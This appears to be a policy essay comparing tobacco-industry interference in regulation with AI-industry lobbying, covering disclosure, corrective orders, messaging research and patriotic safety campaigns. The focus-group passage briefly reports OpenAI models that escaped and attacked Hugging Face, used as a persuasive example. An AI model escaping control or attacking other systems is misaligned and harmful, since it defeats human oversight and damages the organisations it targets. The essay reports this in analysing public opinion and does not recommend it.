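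Most governments accept the principle but have done little about it. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an analysis that found countries had carried out only 16% of the guidelines' recommendations. In Uganda, officials in other departments thought tobacco was the health ministry's business. In Ethiopia, they were used to consulting everyone with a stake in a policy. Such consultation is normally good government and doesn't necessarily mean a company has bought them, but the treaty asks officials to make an exception for the tobacco industry.

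Protection against industry influence can also disappear quickly. In the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), campaigners scored 100 countries on how well they resist the tobacco industry. Over two years, 46 countries got worse and 34 improved, and only 14 had a register of lobbyists. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd, mainly because it repealed its smoke-free generation law, according to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025).

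There is some evidence that keeping the tobacco industry out of policymaking improves policy. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries' scores on an earlier edition of the index with the strength of their tobacco controls, on a scale that runs up to 29. A country with ten more points of interference scored about 0.9 points lower on controls. Of the index's seven components, only a lack of the preventive measures that Article 5.3 is supposed to supply had a statistically significant link of its own to the strength of controls. But if none of the seven mattered, there would still be roughly a 30% chance of at least one such result. Governments that care about smoking probably both restrict lobbyists and pass strong laws, which would produce the same pattern.

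### AI regulators need the companies' information

Gilmore and colleagues think the conflict of interest comes from a company's duty to maximise profit, whatever it sells, so the rule would suit AI companies too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on the examples of the tobacco, drug and oil industries and calls for binding rules on how governments deal with the AI industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

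Nobody outside an AI company can test a model that the company uses only in-house, whereas a health ministry can buy a packet of cigarettes and send it to a laboratory. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that under some laws, a regulator cannot demand information about a model's abilities or the computing power behind it until it has shown that the law covers the model, but it needs that information to show this. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see models before release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

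A full copy of Article 5.3 would therefore leave AI regulators uninformed. It would also shut out Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, along with the companies that opposed such laws. But a regulator can demand a company's test results without asking the company what the rule should say. Governments could copy the parts of Article 5.3 that fit this distinction, by publishing records of meetings and refusing to accept voluntary promises in place of rules. They would also need the legal power to demand information, because officials who depend on a company's goodwill for access have a reason not to annoy it.

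Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a scientific panel of up to 60 experts helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public. If a third of the panel agrees, a member leading an inquiry can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The EU's AI Office decides whether the Commission should do so.

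The ban covers only the term, so an expert could leave a company shortly before it and return shortly afterwards. The regulation does not mention shares, which members would presumably have to declare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares, so the problem is common. The paper proposes that auditors of AI companies have no direct financial stake in them, that auditors' pay not depend on the result, and that people wait before moving between auditor and company.

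These rules are useful only if enough qualified people remain. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way that companies influence it. The paper recommends building technical expertise inside government. Gilmore and colleagues suggest another remedy for biased science, which is to tax the industry and use the money to pay for research through an independent fund. An AI version would need to be as independent of grant-makers who want strict rules as of the companies.

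### What disclosure can and cannot do

American campaigners have tried to make up for the missing treaty by publishing lists. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, searched the lobbying registers of all 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2021 and found 994 registrations for the tobacco industry. Most of the lobbyists also had other clients, including schools and health groups, so a legislator might know a tobacco lobbyist as the representative of one of those clients. In 13 states and the District, the registers did not show how many people at a lobbying firm worked on tobacco.

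The campaign group Demand Progress runs AI Money Watch, a website that uses federal filings to show what Leading the Future spends and which candidates it has endorsed. Voters who relied on it would miss most of the money. By early November 2026, according to Gage, political committees on the safety and anti-industry side had spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. Even a complete count of spending would not show who paid for all of it. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million by then. Most of the other $60 million came from people or organisations the group does not have to name.

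Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Gilmore and colleagues note that it may not reduce bias in research and may even increase it. Judging by the experiments on political ads, naming a donor in the ad itself would probably do more than listing the donor in a database.

### Court-ordered corrections

The US Justice Department sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in a 1,682-page opinion that identified 145 acts of racketeering, and ordered them to publish corrections. The companies appealed for 11 years. From November 2017 they ran full-page statements in at least 50 newspapers and television spots five times a week for a year. The order had specified newspapers, but *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* observes that the media had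 changed a great deal by the time the statements ran.

The corrections covered the diseases that smoking causes, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. None of them dealt with what the companies had said about their critics. A judge can establish that a company lied about nicotine, but can hardly rule on whether a health secretary is paternalistic, and American law protects most opinions of that kind. Corrective statements therefore can't answer accusations of disloyalty the way they can answer denials of harm.

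The same limit would apply to AI. If an AI company told customers that it had tested a model for some danger when it had not, a court or the Federal Trade Commission could order a correction. In the 1970s, the commission made the maker of Listerine advertise that the mouthwash did not prevent colds. But someone would first have to prove the lie, and in the tobacco case the proof came from internal files.

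A 1998 settlement with 46 states dealt with spokesmen more directly by requiring the companies to close the Tobacco Institute, which had organised smokers and tried to have smoking treated as a disability. The companies then found other spokesmen. Rotman and colleagues conclude that policymakers should never trust information from lobbyists who work for the companies that lost the racketeering case "or their allies". That goes too far. The companies' record is a good reason to check what they say, but a retired police officer who shares their view of a menthol ban may still be right about policing.

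### Writing the protection into the rule

A legislator who thinks a grievance is partly justified can often amend the bill to address part of it. For a ban on menthol cigarettes, this means enforcing the ban against manufacturers and shops. To protect people who sell single cigarettes on the street, the law would also have to say that possession is not grounds for a police stop, make health inspectors responsible for small sales, and require police to publish figures on stops over cigarettes. *It's Not Just* (Eggers, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union fears an illicit market in menthols would worsen racial disparities in policing, and the published figures would show whether that happened.

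Laws usually protect small AI firms by exempting them, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Exemptions are simple, but they leave out any small company that builds something dangerous, which was Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from bank regulation, suggests requirements that rise with a model's capability, supervised testing schemes for start-ups, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. The software and grants make compliance cheaper without lowering the standard. Both need funding, though, and a start-up may reasonably doubt that the money will last as long as the rule.

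Workers who lose their jobs to a rule need more than an exemption. In 2018 Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's remaining coal mines. The deal included early retirement for older miners, retraining, and money for the mining areas. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared these areas with similar ones elsewhere and found that the Socialists gained votes there at the next election. Only a couple of thousand miners were left, though, and the unions had helped to write the terms.

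The American record on retraining is less encouraging. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica looked at the main federal programme, which helps workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and found that participants earned less after four years than similar workers outside it. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, and estimated that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Economists still disagree about the benefit after decades of data, so a 50-year-old miner has some reason to distrust a promise of retraining, as would an office worker who heard it from an AI company.

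Offering such protections also tests whether objectors care about the group. But a defender can ignore an exemption, as David Sacks did with SB 53, and most of the audience will never read the bill.

### Rebuttals and advance warnings

If a mining lobby says a dust limit is an attack on miners, a critic can rebut the claim, perhaps with figures on lung disease or jobs lost to machines, or criticize the technique by pointing out that the lobby has changed the subject from dust to loyalty.

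Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested two ways of replying to someone who denied scientific findings, usually about vaccines, in six experiments with 1,773 people, published in 2019. One reply corrected the facts and the other exposed the denier's rhetorical technique. Each reduced the damage, and using both worked no better than using one. The denier did the most harm when nobody replied. The techniques included demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe, so the results may not carry over to a charge of treason, which arouses stronger feelings.

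Researchers and regulators can also warn people about a misleading tactic before they encounter it. In 2017 John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker told people how tobacco companies had used apparent experts to cast doubt on science, then showed them a petition disputing the consensus on climate change. The warning neutralised the petition's effect. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues later made short videos about five manipulation techniques, including scapegoating and attacks on a speaker's character. Viewers got better at recognising the techniques, but when the researchers ran two of the other videos as YouTube advertisements, the improvement was only about five percentage points.

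Warning people about this tactic could lead them to dismiss sincere objections from workers and communities. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news and found that players became readier to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. Similarly, someone who has learned that coal companies use miners to deflect criticism might stop listening to miners. A warning should therefore include a way to tell sincere objections from the tactic, such as asking whether the speaker would accept a narrower rule.

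Researchers and regulators can also describe the harm more concretely. In late July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to messages about AI. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The new script had "a sizable persuasive effect", according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

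An event would plausibly persuade people better than a warning from someone who sells the product, since listeners don't have to guess at anyone's motives. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and openly acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. The summary gives no sample size, control group or sponsor. It calls the arguments in a rival, optimistic script weak, but people who actually hold that view would presumably have written a better one. Participants also did not hear anyone call the critics disloyal.

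The policy findings are still useful. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as a requirement to report incidents, to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that the United States would regulate itself while nothing bound China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. They evidently wanted an answer to the race argument and could accept a treaty as one.

### Messengers from within the group

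When a company says that a rule insults Black smokers, a Black campaigner can reply with more authority than a white health official. The Center for Black Health & Equity trains local coalitions to do this in five modules, from the history of menthol marketing to a plan for changing the law. *Strategies for Effective Capacity-Building in the Fight Against Commercial Tobacco* (Caldwell, Hebert and Bolden, 2024), written by people who work for the center, describes its results in Detroit, where a coalition persuaded the city council, with no member objecting, to ask Michigan to ban flavoured tobacco or at least let cities do so.

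The course can take a year, and by then a legislature may have voted. Caldwell and colleagues also say that national lobbying organisations can derail the process with their top-down approach. The center measures its success by how many coalitions finish the course, which does not show that the course changes laws.

The center's approach awkwardly resembles R.J. Reynolds's work with smokers, since in both cases an outside organisation finds sympathetic people and supplies them with training and messages. The second module already includes planning for a menthol ordinance, so it would not suit a coalition that decided against one. Unlike R.J. Reynolds, the center publishes its methods and its government funding and does not profit from the result. Those differences are substantial, but they give a legislator no reason to treat the coalition as speaking for every Black resident.

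The best measurement of such a campaign comes from New York, where groups funded by the state health department launched *It's Not Just* in May 2021. Its ads showed Black people from communities that tobacco companies had targeted and described menthol's harm to those communities. The campaign aimed the ads at politically and socially active adults of all races, hoping these adults would press for change.

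Eggers and colleagues surveyed 1,000 such adults about a month after the launch and another 1,000 a year later. When shown or played the ads, about 40% said they had come across them in the previous three months. Those people agreed with the campaign's claims more strongly than the rest did, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Black respondents rated the video more effective than white respondents did, so the ads don't seem to have offended the people they portrayed.

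Support for a menthol ban followed a different pattern. On a scale of 1 to 5, white respondents who knew the ads averaged 3.75, compared with 3.40 for those who didn't. Black respondents averaged 3.44 if they knew the ads and 3.45 if they didn't. Eggers and colleagues suggest that many Black New Yorkers had already made up their minds, or that the subject divides them. The campaign was associated with more support among the people the ban would affect least, so lawmakers would be misusing that support if they cited it as proof that "communities of color" wanted the ban.

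It is also uncertain whether the campaign caused any of these differences. The researchers could not afford a survey before the launch, and people who already disliked menthol marketing may have been more likely to remember the ads. The participants came from an online panel, not a random sample. In the first survey, people who knew the ads had taken an average of 1.30 actions against tobacco marketing, such as signing a petition, compared with 1.23 for those who didn't. In the second survey, the figures were 2.03 and 0.38. More than half of the increase in the gap came from a fall among people who had not seen the ads, which the campaign can hardly explain.

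### Patriotic and conservative arguments for safety

Safety advocates increasingly answer the charge of disloyalty with patriotic arguments of their own. In March 2026 a coalition, Alliance for a Better Future, began campaigning for stricter AI rules. Its members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and it planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its chairman, Tim Estes, said in the group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, "We cannot beat China by copying China's values."

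The conservative group Humans First organised a letter asking the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release. More than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, signed it. The letter said that "America First" meant "the protection of our people first", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed safeguards.

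The practical argument for this approach is that people listen more readily to their own side. In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues found that American conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading an appeal to patriotism and respect for authority. But Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported the same year that presenting climate policy in terms of other benefits, such as jobs and health, did little to raise support for it, so changing the wording alone may achieve less than campaigners hope.

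There is also a better reason, which is that many of these people mean what they say. Members of the Alliance had worked on children's safety online before they turned to AI, and a conservative who wants to protect families from a chatbot is acting on their own values. Patriotic reasons for a safety rule can be sound too, since a rule against the theft of models protects the country as well as the public. It is also hard to accuse Bannon and his co-signatories of belonging to the "woke left".

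Safety advocates may end up using the same tactic as their opponents. The Humans First letter attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and Estes's remark implies that companies without safeguards share the values of the Chinese government. Neither statement describes what a model might do or how a review would prevent it. The letter also called for a specific rule, which readers can judge on its merits. An advocate can argue with evidence that a rule would protect American families, but saying that its opponents don't care about those families is a loyalty accusation.

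Advocates who rely on patriotism may also strengthen people who use it against them. Tom Cotton was one of the four Republicans in Public First Action's ads, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. A month earlier, he had asked the Justice Department to investigate opponents of data centres as agents of Chinese influence. Cotton also favours strict chip controls, so the group had a reason to choose him. But its money helped a senator whose method other officials could use against safety groups. Patriotic advocates may make it harder to win support for an agreement with China, even though most of the worried conservative men in the Engagious groups wanted one.

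### Foreign-agent laws and donor lists as weapons

Safety groups that ask for more disclosure should consider who would enforce it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that proposals for AI rules rarely address the danger that the regulator itself becomes the threat. In Nigeria, campaigners who try to hold their government to Article 5.3 face intimidation, legal harassment and credible threats to their safety, according to a WHO report (2026). After the Justice Department's notice of September 2026, some American protesters feared prosecution as foreign agents.

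The most important safeguard is a narrow definition. A law should apply to people who act on a foreign government's instructions, not to people who agree with it or receive money from abroad. In 2024 Georgia's parliament instead ordered organisations to register if more than 20% of their funding came from abroad. This covered a health charity with a large enough foreign grant, even if nobody abroad told it what to say. Congress could tighten the American law by removing the loose word "request" and requiring the department to send a civil notice, with time to register, before it prosecutes anyone for filing late.

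Donor disclosure rules need a minimum amount, because voters have good reason to know who gave $20 million to a campaign on AI but little reason to know who gave $50 to a residents' group. The rules should apply equally to both sides, which would mean naming the large donors behind Public First Action as well as those behind Build American AI. A body that the president does not control should enforce them. When a company demands documents in a lawsuit, as OpenAI did, a judge can limit the demand to documents relevant to the case.

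Some groups need an exemption even from fair disclosure rules. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not make the Socialist Workers Party name its donors, because the party had shown evidence of threats, harassment and police surveillance. An exemption like this could protect a small group that officials had called traitors, but it could also protect a front group. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names, and one of the groups that won the case was a foundation with close ties to the Koch family, whose fortune comes largely from oil. The 1982 approach is safer, because a group has to produce evidence that its supporters are in danger before it can keep their names secret.
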